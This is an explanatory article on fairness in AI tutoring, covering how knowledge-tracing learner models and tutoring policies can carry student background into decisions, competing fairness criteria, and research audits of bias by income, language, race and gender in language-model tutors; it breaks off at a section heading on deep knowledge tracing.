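# Fairness in AI tutoring: using student background as a constraint on personalisation

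## How AI tutors adapt to students, and what fair treatment could mean

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one student at a time and adjusts its exercises, hints or explanations to that student. Researchers built such programs for decades before large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the older "intelligent tutoring systems", people wrote each teaching strategy and feedback rule by hand. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can now build a fluent conversational tutor from a single prompt. Products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students.

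An AI tutor can use information about a student to teach that student better, but doing so can also be unfair. The tutor can treat the student as typical of people from similar homes, and so pass on a disadvantage that began outside the lesson. One proposed remedy uses a student's background to limit what the tutor may do, as well as to predict what the student will do. How a tutor works determines what this limit would apply to.

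### One step of tutoring

Adak and colleagues describe tutoring as a loop. The tutor collects evidence from the student, uses it to estimate what the student knows, chooses an action based on that estimate, and then collects new evidence from the student's response. The learner model makes the estimate. The tutoring policy is the rule that turns the estimate into an action, such as setting the next exercise, giving a hint or ending practice. A bank of prepared material or a language model then supplies the words on the screen.

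Kadir (2026), in *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, describes a tutor for middle-school mathematics that keeps these parts separate. Its learner model does knowledge tracing, which means estimating a student's mastery over time from the record of right and wrong answers. The method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from 1994 and stores, for each skill, the probability *p* that the student has mastered it. It also needs the probability *s* of a slip (a wrong answer despite mastery), the probability *g* of a lucky guess, and the probability *t* that a student without the skill picks it up from one attempt. After a correct answer, the standard update has two steps:

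- *p′* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*], which revises the estimate in light of the answer;
- *p*(new) = *p′* + (1 − *p′*)*t*, which adds the chance that the attempt itself taught the skill.

The policy in Kadir's tutor is a set of fixed rules. If the probability of mastery passes 0.95, the student moves to the next problem. Otherwise the tutor gives feedback, a hint or encouragement, but it withholds hints from students who have not yet made an attempt. A language model then phrases these decisions, with an instruction not to change them. In simulations with synthetic students, this design followed its teaching rules every time, while the same language model working from one all-purpose prompt followed them 62.4% of the time. The perfect score is close to guaranteed because the rules are ordinary code, which also has the advantage that anyone can read it and check which facts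 about a student affect a decision.

Few language-model tutors are this easy to inspect. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 20 had an explicit estimate of the student's state, and 14 of those used it to choose a later action. Without an explicit estimate, any adaptation happens inside the language model as it processes the conversation, which makes it much harder to find where a student's background made a difference.

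### Where background can enter

A learner-context variable is any recorded fact about a student or the student's situation that a tutor could use, such as prior knowledge, first language, family income or anxiety. A background variable is one that the student brings from outside the lesson and cannot easily change, such as family income, race, gender or first language. A background variable can affect every part of the loop, sometimes without anyone having added it.

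Unfairness can enter through the data an AI tutor collects about students. If a student understands fractions but misreads a word problem in a second language, the tutor records only a wrong answer. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, call this stage measurement, and they also trace unfairness to the later stages of fitting a model and acting on its output. They argue that data reduce a student to a narrow set of values, which may misrepresent some groups more than others.

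Student background could most obviously enter the learner model through the starting estimate. Before the first answer, the tutor has to assume some probability of mastery, and a designer could let that number depend on background because doing so makes early predictions more accurate. Background would then be a predictive feature, a variable given to a model as input to improve its predictions or choices. In an invented example with *s* = 0.1, *g* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.1, one student starts at 0.5 because students from similar families often know the skill already, and another starts at 0.2. Both answer correctly, and their estimates rise to 0.84 and 0.58. After another correct answer, they rise to 0.96 and 0.87. With a threshold of 0.95, the first student moves on after two correct answers, while the second needs a third. The tutor has treated two students with identical answers differently,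 even though its policy never used family background.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a tutor that makes such a starting prediction in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. Its learner model tracks how many serious attempts a student needs to solve a problem, and its policy picks one of four difficulty levels for the next exercise. Homework usually ran to 15 problems per module, which leaves little time to correct a poor first guess, so the researchers trained a model on earlier students to supply a better one. The main text describes inputs from a pre-study survey and from earlier modules, but the supplement lists only behaviour, such as solving times and the quality of chats with the tutor. A baseline survey for the course also asked about demographics and parents' education. Nothing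 in the study shows that the starting estimate used those answers, but a working tutor could use them there.

A policy can also use background directly. A programmer might write a rule that gives one group more hints. More likely, a policy that learns from data would come to repeat an action that had worked well for students with a certain profile.

A student's background could also affect the wording of a lesson. *Pxplore*, the system in *Personalized Learning Path Planning with Goal-Driven Learner State Modeling* (2025), passes the learner profile, the learning history and the chosen action to the model that writes the lesson. If such a profile contained family income, income could affect the explanation even if it didn't affect the choice of exercise. Kadir's tutor sends its language model only the skill, the mastery estimate, the attempt counts, the state of the rules and the relevant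 dialogue, but a student may mention home or family in that dialogue. Experiments can test whether language models teach differently when they have such cues.

### Background and other facts about a student

Most of what a tutor stores describes the student's work with the tutor rather than the student's background. The programming tutor IntelliCode (David and Ghosh, 2025), for example, keeps mastery estimates, misconceptions, review schedules and signs of engagement, all of which can change within days.

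The difference matters because the two kinds of variable support different inferences. If a student has just failed three problems on negative numbers, a tutor that offers an easier one is responding to something the student did, and the student can overturn its estimate by getting the next problem right. Family income doesn't show whether a particular student understands negative numbers. At best it supports a statement about an average, and the student can't change their family's income by answering correctly. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, suggest a similar test for deciding which groups deserve attention beyond those that discrimination law already protects, based on past discrimination and how far a person can change their membership of the group. The groups in the studies they review include rural and urban students and children from military families.

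Prior knowledge can itself be a partial proxy for a student's background. A proxy is a variable that can stand in for a background variable because the two are strongly correlated, as a postcode can for family income. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of Advanced Placement courses, the college-level classes in American high schools. A model that rewards grades in these courses works against students whose schools don't offer them, and those schools are disproportionately in low-income districts. A tutor that uses only current knowledge will therefore still give richer and poorer students different exercises on average. Often it should, since students who have had less teaching may need more practice.

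How a tutor uses a background variable, such as first language, matters as much as the type of variable. A tutor that simplifies its sentences for a student who is still learning English removes an obstacle. If it also simplifies the mathematics, it holds the student to a lower standard for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

### The Rice and OpenStax proposal

Liu, Bradford and colleagues (2025) want AI tutors to know far more about students than they do now. Their December white paper, *Learning Context*, comes mainly from Rice University and OpenStax, the free-textbook publisher based there. It proposes a record, called the "learning context", that would follow a student from one AI tool to the next. The record would cover the student, the people the student learns with, the content, the timing and the digital setting. Information about the student would include background (such as age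 and English-learner status), prior knowledge, traits such as conscientiousness and anxiety, and cognitive factors such as working memory.

Liu and colleagues propose using context as a limit in a passage on choosing teaching actions. They write that context variables can act "both as predictive features to improve accuracy and as ethical constraints". The constraints are meant to keep personalisation educationally valid and equitable, and to stop the AI from reinforcing biases based on a student's background. This proposal is one sentence long, and the paper contains no method for carrying it out. It has no formula, no list of which variables should constrain what, and no test of whether a tutor complies. The same passage proposes training policies on a reward that combines learning gains, engagement and emotional stability, with no term for differences between groups.

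Liu and colleagues warn that models might use a student's background or past performance to lower expectations, and they call for research on detecting and preventing this. They also plan to monitor fairness once the system is in use. But their minimum conditions for wider release cover only average learning gains, accuracy in classifying students' states, privacy and running costs, so a tutor could meet all of these while teaching one group much better than another.

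Their own small experiments suggest that a constraint would be useful. In one, a language model chose teaching strategies for an anxious calculus student, and the researchers removed one fact at a time from her profile to see how far the choices shifted, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Removing an irrelevant hobby shifted them by 0.273, compared with 0.207 for her confidence in her own ability and only 0.080 for her ability to regulate her effort. The experiment did not vary income or race, so it is indirect evidence about background. Still, a model that gives a hobby more weight than a student's ability to regulate her effort cannot be trusted to weigh background appropriately.

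### What a constraint could equalise

A fairness constraint is a condition, stated in terms of student groups or swapped backgrounds, that a tutor's predictions, decisions or outcomes must meet. The proposal leaves open what the condition should make equal. There are at least three candidates:

- **Treatment.** Two students with the same record of answers get the same next exercise, whatever their parents earn.
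- **Accuracy.** The tutor overlooks a skill that a student has mastered equally often for native speakers and for second-language learners.
- **Learning outcomes.** Students from poorer and richer families gain equally from the course, or finish it with equal average scores.

Two formulas from machine learning recur in this field, and neither of them measures learning. Let *A* be a student's group, let *D* = 1 when the tutor declares a skill mastered, and let *Y* = 1 when the student really has mastered it. Demographic parity requires the tutor to declare mastery at the same rate in both groups:

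Pr(*D* = 1 | *A* = 0) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1)

Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires equal rates among students whose true state is the same:

Pr(*D* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Suppose each group has 100 students, and 60 in one group but only 40 in the other have mastered a skill. A tutor that judged every student correctly would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity. To reach parity at 50 in each group, it would have to hold back ten students in the first group who know the skill and advance ten in the second who do not. The ten who advance too early would lose practice they need, and their group was already behind. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups truly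 differ.

They also object that parity does not ensure fairness, because a system can select the same percentage from each group while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the related argument that a model can satisfy demographic parity and still treat groups differently. Kizilcec and Lee, who call the criterion "independence", consider it more useful where groups start out equal or where the system's action has negative consequences for students.

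Equalised odds fits the purpose of a learner model better, but it also has gaps. A tutor that marked every student as having mastered every skill would satisfy it. It also requires knowing *Y*, which here is mastery. A bank eventually finds out who repaid a loan, but nobody observes mastery directly, so researchers have to use the student's next answer or a test score instead. If the test understates what one group knows, a tutor's estimates can match the test equally well for every group and still be wrong about that one.

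Equal accuracy can also conflict with equal treatment. Kizilcec and Lee note that equalising error rates typically requires a different decision threshold for each group. A tutor might end practice at a mastery estimate of 0.95 for one group and 0.90 for another, so two students with the same estimate would get different amounts of practice because of their background. The tutor would also need to know each student's group to apply the thresholds. People who object in principle to treating students by group will reject this approach, while those who think 0.95 already means different things for the two groups will see it as a correction.

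### How everyone can gain while inequality grows

Even a tutor that is equally accurate for all students may not benefit them equally. Kizilcec and Lee describe three possible patterns when two groups start from different levels and a school introduces something that helps students in general. The scores below are invented to illustrate these patterns.

| Pattern | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap in average scores |
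|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 70 → 75 | 50 → 65 | 20 → 10 |
| Constant | 70 → 80 | 50 → 60 | 20 → 20 |
| Widening | 70 → 85 | 50 → 55 | 20 → 30 |

Both groups improve in every row, and the average gain across the equal-sized groups is ten points each time, so a report of average gains would make the three tutors look identical. Kizilcec and Lee associate the constant gap with equality, since each group receives the same benefit, and the narrowing gap with equity, since the group that was behind receives more. They add that most studies of educational technology have found results consistent with a widening gap, though the studies they cite predate language-model tutors.

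The pattern also depends on which groups a researcher compares. In the Taipei trial, adapting the order of exercises raised beginners' exam scores by 0.215 standard deviations relative to a fixed order, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008). This suggests that adaptation narrowed the gap between beginners and more experienced students. It does not show how the gap between richer and poorer students changed, since each of those groups may include both beginners and experienced students.

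The size of a group gap in test scores is also an incomplete guide. If the advantaged group fell from 70 to 60 while the disadvantaged group stayed at 50, the gap would shrink to ten points, as in the table's first row, but nobody would have learned more. A constraint on the gap alone would allow this kind of change, called levelling down, which narrows a group gap while making at least one group worse off.

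## How language-model tutors treat students of different backgrounds

Since most language-model tutors are hard to inspect from the inside, researchers look for the effects of background in what the tutors write.

### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers give a tutor the same task twice, change only the student's stated or implied background, and compare the responses. For example, they might submit an essay once with a note that the writer is Black and once with a note that the writer is White. The essay's quality cannot explain any difference in the comments, but chance can, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Researchers therefore run many pairs and check whether the differences go in the same direction more often than chance would produce.

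The background cue can be a label such as "low-income", a name, or the student's own way of writing. Labels make the cleanest test, but few students tell a tutor their family income. Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (*LLMs are Biased Teachers*, 2024) used labels and defended the choice by citing earlier work in which language models inferred demographic details from student essays.

A paired test checks only for equal treatment. It can show that two students received different explanations of the same problem, but not which explanation would have taught each student better.

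### Explanations

Weissburg and colleagues gave nine models the role of a teacher and tried 27 student labels covering race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations at different levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers calculated a reading level for it. They averaged three readability formulas, which estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The best known of these, Flesch–Kincaid, is:

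grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula does not measure content, so if a model makes its sentences five words longer on average, the grade level rises by almost two even when the mathematics stays the same.

Income labels produced the highest average bias score, and sex and race the lowest. The direction of the bias varied. GPT-4o chose simpler news articles for "female" students than for "male" ones, and harder articles for disabled students than for able-bodied ones. When it wrote its own explanations, both patterns reversed.

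The high score for income may not reflect a large difference in text difficulty. The researchers divided each label's result by the spread of results within its category, so their formula, as printed, gives the same scores to three groups with average levels of 2, 3 and 4 as to three groups with 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. Many of the models also chose unexpectedly easy texts for students labelled "high-income", as they did for those labelled "expert", which may have affected the income score.

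In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) reused both tasks but also reported differences in grade levels, which are easier to interpret. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics and science problems, using 100 invented student profiles from India and 100 from the United States. Each profile combined several facts, such as income, college, location, disability, and caste or race, so two profiles could differ in many ways at once. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each fact by comparing averages across a roughly balanced sample.

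Income affected the results for all four models and both countries. Its effect, measured with Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. The highest value comes from a task in which Qwen played the student and chose a level for itself, so it is weak evidence about teaching. The effects on written explanations were smaller. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini wrote at an average grade level of 11.11 for high-income Indian profiles and 10.68 for low-income ones, compared with 11.23 and 10.62 for American profiles. On the Flesch–Kincaid formula alone, the Indian difference would amount to about one extra word per sentence. A student would probably not notice this in a single explanation, but it could matter if it recurred throughout a course.

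College prestige had the next most consistent effect, with *d* between 0.17 and 0.46. The models wrote more complex explanations for students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and Ivy League universities than for those at state or community colleges. Most models also wrote more simply for disabled students, by up to *d* = 0.38, though GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite for Indian profiles.

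Gupta and colleagues report that the language of a student's schooling had the largest single effect in India. This is true at the extremes, where every explanation in the top tenth by grade level on the mathematics problems went to a profile with English-medium schooling. On the standardised measure, however, the effect was only 0.14 to 0.26, lower than the range for income.

Caste, race and gender mostly made no significant difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Among the exceptions, GPT-4o gave simpler mathematics explanations to one Hispanic category than to White students (*d* = 0.31). A student's college could also act as a proxy for race. Students at historically Black colleges received simpler explanations than Ivy League students (*d* = 0.28), but the difference between community colleges and the Ivy League was nearly as large (*d* = 0.24), so prestige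 may explain most of the effect.

Combinations of facts about a student produced larger differences. High-income IIT students received explanations 1.15 grade levels above those for low-income students at state colleges, and the largest difference between profiles was 2.55 levels. Gupta and colleagues conclude that disadvantages compound, meaning that their combined effect is larger than their separate effects would predict. Their results for caste and disability only partly fit this conclusion. Disability lowered the grade level by 0.74 for students in the General category, which is not legally recognised as disadvantaged by caste. It lowered the level by more (1.06) for students from India's Scheduled Tribes but by less (0.54) for students from the Scheduled Castes, although both groups are legally recognised as disadvantaged.

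Readability scores do not measure whether an explanation is complete or correct. Qwen explained an alternating-current circuit to a high-income student at an IIT and to a disabled, low-income student at a state college in a rural area. The first explanation had a readability score of 18.66 and the second 8.42. The second used its limited space on definitions, while the first went on to the correct answer but made a mistake along the way. It subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 volts and concluded that the capacitor had 100 volts across it. Voltages in such a circuit do not add in this way, and the correct value is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts.

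### Advice about courses and careers

Recommending a course or a career has greater consequences for a student than shortening sentences. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to act as school counsellors. They wrote 900 short descriptions of students and inserted either one of 14 background labels or only "a student". The models gave 243,000 answers, on a scale from 1 to 4, to questions such as whether the student should enter the workforce or aim for a good university.

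Income again had the most consistent effect. When the description contained little except the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below the unlabelled student's, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points above. The effects of race depended more on the question. The models rated Asian students and African American girls above the unlabelled student in college counselling, but rated Hispanic boys below the unlabelled student for gifted programmes. They rated immigrant students slightly above the unlabelled student overall, but below when asked whether they were gifted.

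The models showed much less bias when they had better information about the student. The average size of the bias was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. For the labels about social class, it fell from 0.31 with almost no information to 0.08 with average grades. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models fall back on demographic associations when they lack facts about the individual. If so, the effect of background on a tutor may be strongest in the first few minutes, before the student has answered many questions.

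Facts about the students did not help every model. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher than the unlabelled one when it had average grades for both. GPT-5.2 had the least bias of the six, and only the "working-class" label changed its ratings significantly. Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings differed most between richer and poorer students. A school's choice of model could therefore matter as much as the information the school gives it.

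### Feedback on writing

Comments on an essay can vary more in tone and emphasis. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models to comment, as a middle-school English teacher, on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They submitted each essay once without a description of the writer and, according to The Hechinger Report, 12 more times with different descriptions. They then identified the words that became more common with each description.

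The models concentrated on spelling and grammar when students were labelled as English learners, and commented more on evidence and reasoning when the same essays lacked that label. They also corrected the English of students labelled Hispanic more often, although that label does not indicate how well a student writes English. The models gave Black students more praise, more encouragement to draw on personal experience, and fewer corrections. Comments for White students dealt more with argument and evidence.

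Girls received warmer comments, with words such as "love", and boys received more requests for evidence. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which models stressed the technical skills of male students and the enthusiasm or personal traits of female students.

Tan and colleagues see harm in both excessive praise and missing criticism. They compare the pattern to findings that human teachers, especially White teachers, sometimes overpraise minority students and withhold criticism for fear of appearing racist. A student who receives only praise may feel encouraged but has less guidance for revising.

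To measure the shifts, the researchers took the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label and calculated their share of all the feedback. Labelling a student Black raised the share from about 1.0% to 2.9%. It rose from 4.9% to 8.7% for English learners, but only from 6.1% to 6.7% for girls. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them. Comparing the labels is more informative and suggests that gender had the weakest effect.

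The patterns for race and gender also depended on the essay topic. When the researchers analysed their two topics separately, only 24–38% of the typical words for these labels matched across topics, compared with 63–72% for labels about achievement, learning needs and motivation. Some of the words that did not match were near-synonyms. Names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels, so a tutor that knows only a student's name may treat groups more evenly than these results suggest.

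According to Education Week (2026), schools commonly use tools such as MagicSchool that are built on these four models, but the study did not include the newest models. Such tools also add their own instructions and lesson material to the model, which could strengthen or weaken the patterns. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by examining one tutor on several foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. Changing only the model lets researchers tell how much it contributes. According to *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), this evaluation did not cover teaching strategies such as diagnosing errors or withholding answers.

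### Whole tutoring conversations

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark to examine these strategies over a whole conversation. They tested five tutors:

- LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small general-purpose models;
- TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training in tutoring;
- DeepSeek-R1-70B, a larger model trained to reason step by step;
- GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI.

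Each tutor helped a simulated student with problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A language model played the student, with instructions to be unmotivated, make frequent mistakes and often ask for the answer. These instructions did not mention the student's background. The tutor's instructions included one of nine background details: female or male; immigrant or native-born; a first language of English or another language; and a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. The conversation ended when the tutor gave or confirmed the answer, or after ten turns.

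Another language model then judged every turn by the tutor on five measures:

- whether the tutor recognised the student's mistake;
- whether it gave away the answer or a key step;
- whether it broke the problem down with a specific question;
- whether it left the student with a real task to do next;
- whether it softened its corrections.

Four more measures did not need a judge: the number of turns, words per turn, the share of turns with a question, and the ratio of the tutor's words to the student's.

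To compare two groups, the researchers subtracted one group's score from the other's on every problem and ranked the differences by size. If *W*⁺ is the sum of the ranks for differences in one direction and *W*⁻ the sum for the other direction, the effect is:

*r* = (*W*⁺ − *W*⁻) / (*W*⁺ + *W*⁻)

A value of 0 means that the differences balance out, and a value of 1 or −1 means that they all favour the same group. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 as large enough to matter in practice. But *r* measures how lopsided the differences are, not how often they occur. For example, a tutor might score the same for both groups on 480 out of 500 problems, better for the first group on 14 and better for the second on 6, always by the same amount. Then *r* would be (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4, even though the two groups' scores were the same on 96% of the problems.

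Background affected different behaviours in different subjects. In mathematics, the largest differences were mostly in how tutors broke down problems, set the next task and recognised mistakes. In physics and chemistry, background had more effect on how gently tutors corrected students, and usually also on how they recognised mistakes. LLaMA-3.1-8B was the most even-handed tutor. The average effect of background on its behaviour exceeded 0.10 in only one of the 12 combinations of subject and background variable, compared with seven for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a more capable tutor is not necessarily fairer.

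No group was consistently favoured. In the comparison between girls and boys, the effect for Qwen's softening of corrections was +0.248 in chemistry and −0.512 in physics, so the favoured group changed with the subject. The benchmark averages effects without their signs, which hides such reversals. It also makes small effects look more solid than they are, because random differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

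The confidence intervals in the detailed results help distinguish real effects from noise. Of the 75 intervals for each characteristic, 21 exclude zero for first language, 12 for family income and 10 for gender. Chance alone would produce about four. Background therefore did affect the tutors, though most individual effects could be noise.

#### Names and conflicting information

The researchers also replaced the explicit facts with four names: Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon. Averaged over the tutors, the effects on the five teaching measures were about 0.07 in mathematics and chemistry and 0.14 in physics. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had treated students most evenly when given explicit facts, showed the largest effect of any tutor when given names, at 0.205 in physics. A developer who tested it only with explicit facts would have missed this. Because the experiment used only one name for each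 combination of gender and ethnicity, it cannot separate a reaction to Asian names in general from a reaction to "Wei". It also included no names typical of Black or Hispanic students.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues told the simulated student that it was male or female, and told the tutor either the same gender or the opposite one. Conflicting information led to larger differences than matching information in 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject. For GPT-5-mini in physics, the average effect rose from 0.165 to 0.290. The researchers see this as evidence that what the tutors were told about gender was a major source of the differences.

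The differences grew when the simulated student was also given the background information, which suggests that the student's instructions changed the conversation too. If only the tutor's information had mattered, the differences would have been equally large in both cases. This problem does not affect the main experiment, in which the student's instructions never mentioned background.

#### Training a model to tutor

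The developers of TutorRL-7B trained it from Qwen2.5-7B using reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that scored well as teaching. Comparing the two models can therefore show how training in tutoring changes these effects. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training redistributed bias without removing it. In physics, the average effect of background on how much the model softened corrections fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while its effect on recognising mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212.

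The training also changed which background variables mattered. The table gives the average effect on the five teaching measures before and after it.

| Background variable | Mathematics | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.060 → 0.101 | 0.113 → 0.036 | 0.187 → 0.142 |
| Family income | 0.105 → 0.087 | 0.159 → 0.044 | 0.156 → 0.104 |
| First language | 0.069 → 0.144 | 0.114 → 0.177 | 0.081 → 0.137 |
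| Immigration | 0.140 → 0.052 | 0.080 → 0.069 | 0.096 → 0.048 |

After the training, the effects of income and immigration fell in every subject, but the effect of first language rose in every subject. The average across the whole table fell from 0.113 to 0.095, a small improvement, though students with a first language other than English may have been treated more differently than before. A developer who checked only for income bias would have missed the increased effect of first language. The comparison covers a single pair of models, so other training methods could have different results.

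### Why the audits disagree about income

Gupta and colleagues found that income had the most pervasive effect on explanations, whereas Zhao and colleagues found larger effects for first language and immigration than for income and gender. The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Averaged over all tutors and subjects in the benchmark, the effect was 0.120 for first language, 0.102 for income, 0.097 for immigration and 0.084 for gender. Immigration ranks high mainly because of DeepSeek-R1-70B, which had some of the largest effects. Without that model, first language and income tie at 0.106, and immigration has the smallest effect.

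The audits also tested different background variables. In the explanation audit, all the American profiles had English-medium schooling and none mentioned immigration, so the audit could not have detected an effect of either variable among them. The language of schooling did vary among the Indian profiles, where it had an effect.

The information a tutor has about the student probably matters as well. In the explanation audit, the model had only a profile of the student, so income and college were among the few clues to how much the student had already learned. In the benchmark, the tutor could respond to the student's mistakes. The counselling study found that concrete facts greatly reduced the effect of social class, and the student's answers may have done the same in the benchmark.

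Finally, the audits measured different things. A readability score reflects the length of words and sentences, but not whether a tutor noticed an error. A tutor could write at the same level for rich and poor students and still overlook more mistakes by second-language learners. Neither audit used the other's measures, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

### An early test with real students

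In 2024, UPchieve, a non-profit that offers free tutoring to low-income American students, used transcripts of real sessions to test language models for racial bias. For *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimate each student's score on a standardised mathematics test from the transcripts, then compared the estimates with the actual scores. The racial groups consisted of different students with different conversations, so this was not a paired test.

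The researchers found no statistically significant difference between racial groups for either model (*p* = 0.883 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.549 for Claude 3 Opus). The study started with only 66 sessions, and the reported statistics imply that the GPT-4 Turbo comparison used 46 of them, split among five groups. Averages for Hispanic students were about 7% lower than for White students, and those for students who were both Black and Hispanic were about 15% lower. With so few sessions, the researchers could not tell whether such differences were real. The result is weak evidence that the models were fair, and newer models have since replaced both.

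UPchieve also noticed that the models tended to accept students' statements that they were bad at mathematics, whatever their work showed. This could disadvantage students from cultures that value modesty. The researchers suggest this effect as one possible reason for a large but statistically insignificant gap between Asian students' actual and estimated scores.

The researchers had originally planned a paired test, in which a model would rewrite transcripts in African American English or in a mixture of Spanish and English. They abandoned it because the rewritten versions were stereotyped or simply in standard Spanish. In a later study of nonstandard English and the automated scoring of mathematics answers, researchers instead converted the dialect features in students' answers to standard English. Small numbers of dialect features made no difference to GPT's scores. This is a more direct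 test than UPchieve's, but it concerns grading, and a model that grades two answers equally might still respond to them differently as a tutor.

### Simulated students and automated judges

Simulated students let researchers run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to biased teaching. But simulated students do not learn, so only trials with real students can show whether students learn less from a tutor that overlooks more of their mistakes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that language models also differ from real learners in the errors they make, how long they persist and when they ask for help.

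Their simulated student was also the same struggling, unmotivated learner every time. A strong student might lose more from a tutor with low expectations, or might correct the tutor's impression within a few answers. The student's background was only a label, whereas a real student who is still learning English writes differently from a native speaker. The tutor would react to that writing as well as to what it had read about the student.

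Three human annotators checked the automated judge on 180 turns, and its agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the measure. When a tutor asked a question and then answered it in the same turn, the judge was too generous, sometimes giving the tutor credit for guiding the student. Zhao and colleagues argue that this error cannot distort the comparison because it affects both groups equally, but that holds only if tutors answer their own questions equally often for both groups. If a tutor did so more often for immigrant students, the inflated scores would hide the kind of unequal treatment that the benchmark is meant to detect.

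The audits also disagree on what counts as good teaching. The benchmark scores a softened correction as better than a blunt one, but Tan and colleagues regard gentle comments as harmful when they replace substantive criticism. A tutor that was gentle with Black students and direct with White students might therefore seem to favour Black students in one study and disadvantage them in the other.

### When a simpler explanation helps

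The same difficulty arises with simpler explanations. Gupta and colleagues object that the models simplified their explanations based on a student's profile, without any evidence of what the student could understand. They make no claim about which level of complexity is best for learning, and they accept that simpler English may benefit students with limited English.

Cognitive load theory can help distinguish helpful simplifications from harmful ones. The theory, as summarised in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), divides the mental effort of learning into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load from its presentation, and germane load from the work of building new knowledge into long-term memory. Shorter sentences can reduce extraneous load and leave the student more attention for the problem.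 But if the tutor also carries out the difficult step, it removes germane load, the effort through which the student would have learned. Delikoura and colleagues warn that language-model tools can reduce extraneous and germane load at once, because a student who never has to stop and think may not notice what is missing.

A readability formula would give a lower reading level whether a tutor simplified its wording or lowered the standard of work, so a researcher has to check whether the student still does the same mathematics. Suppose a tutor explains a circuit problem in short sentences but still asks a student with limited English to work out the voltage across the capacitor. The student has lost nothing through the simpler wording. If the tutor defines a capacitor and never reaches the calculation, it has lowered the standard of work, unless the student has shown that they needed the definition.

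It also matters why a tutor simplifies, because a student's mistakes are evidence of what that student needs and a background label is not. In the essay experiment, the models were given the student's work. An English learner who makes many spelling mistakes may well need comments on spelling, but the models commented more on evidence and reasoning in the same essay when they were not told that the writer was an English learner.

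## Unequal errors in estimating what students know

A student's mistakes are better evidence of what they know than a background label, but a tutor's records don't distinguish mistakes caused by misreading a question from those caused by a gap in knowledge. If misreadings are more common in one group, a learner model can underestimate what that group knows, even if it has no data on students' backgrounds.

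### What one wrong answer does to an estimate

Bayesian knowledge tracing starts from an estimate of prior knowledge, *p*, and updates it using the probabilities of a slip (*s*), a guess (*g*) and learning from one attempt (*t*). After a wrong answer, the learning step is the same as after a correct one, but the step before it becomes:

*p′* = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

In the earlier example, with *s* = 0.1, *g* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.1, the student who started at 0.5 moved on after two correct answers. If that student slips on the first question instead, *p′* = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 0.11, and the learning step raises this to 0.20. The student then needs three correct answers to pass 0.95, and so answers four questions in total instead of two.

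The standard form of the model uses the same slip probability for every student. If a student who is still learning English slips on 30% of word problems, the estimate after that wrong answer should be 0.35 instead of 0.20. The tutor would treat an error that came partly from difficulty with reading as a gap in mathematics.

In *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Barrett, Day and Gal used public data and found that the errors of Bayesian knowledge tracing varied with students' gender and with whether their families received income support. They think the likely cause is that the model's slip parameter ignores how quickly a student answered, although a very fast wrong answer may be more likely to be careless.

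### What deep knowledge tracing changes

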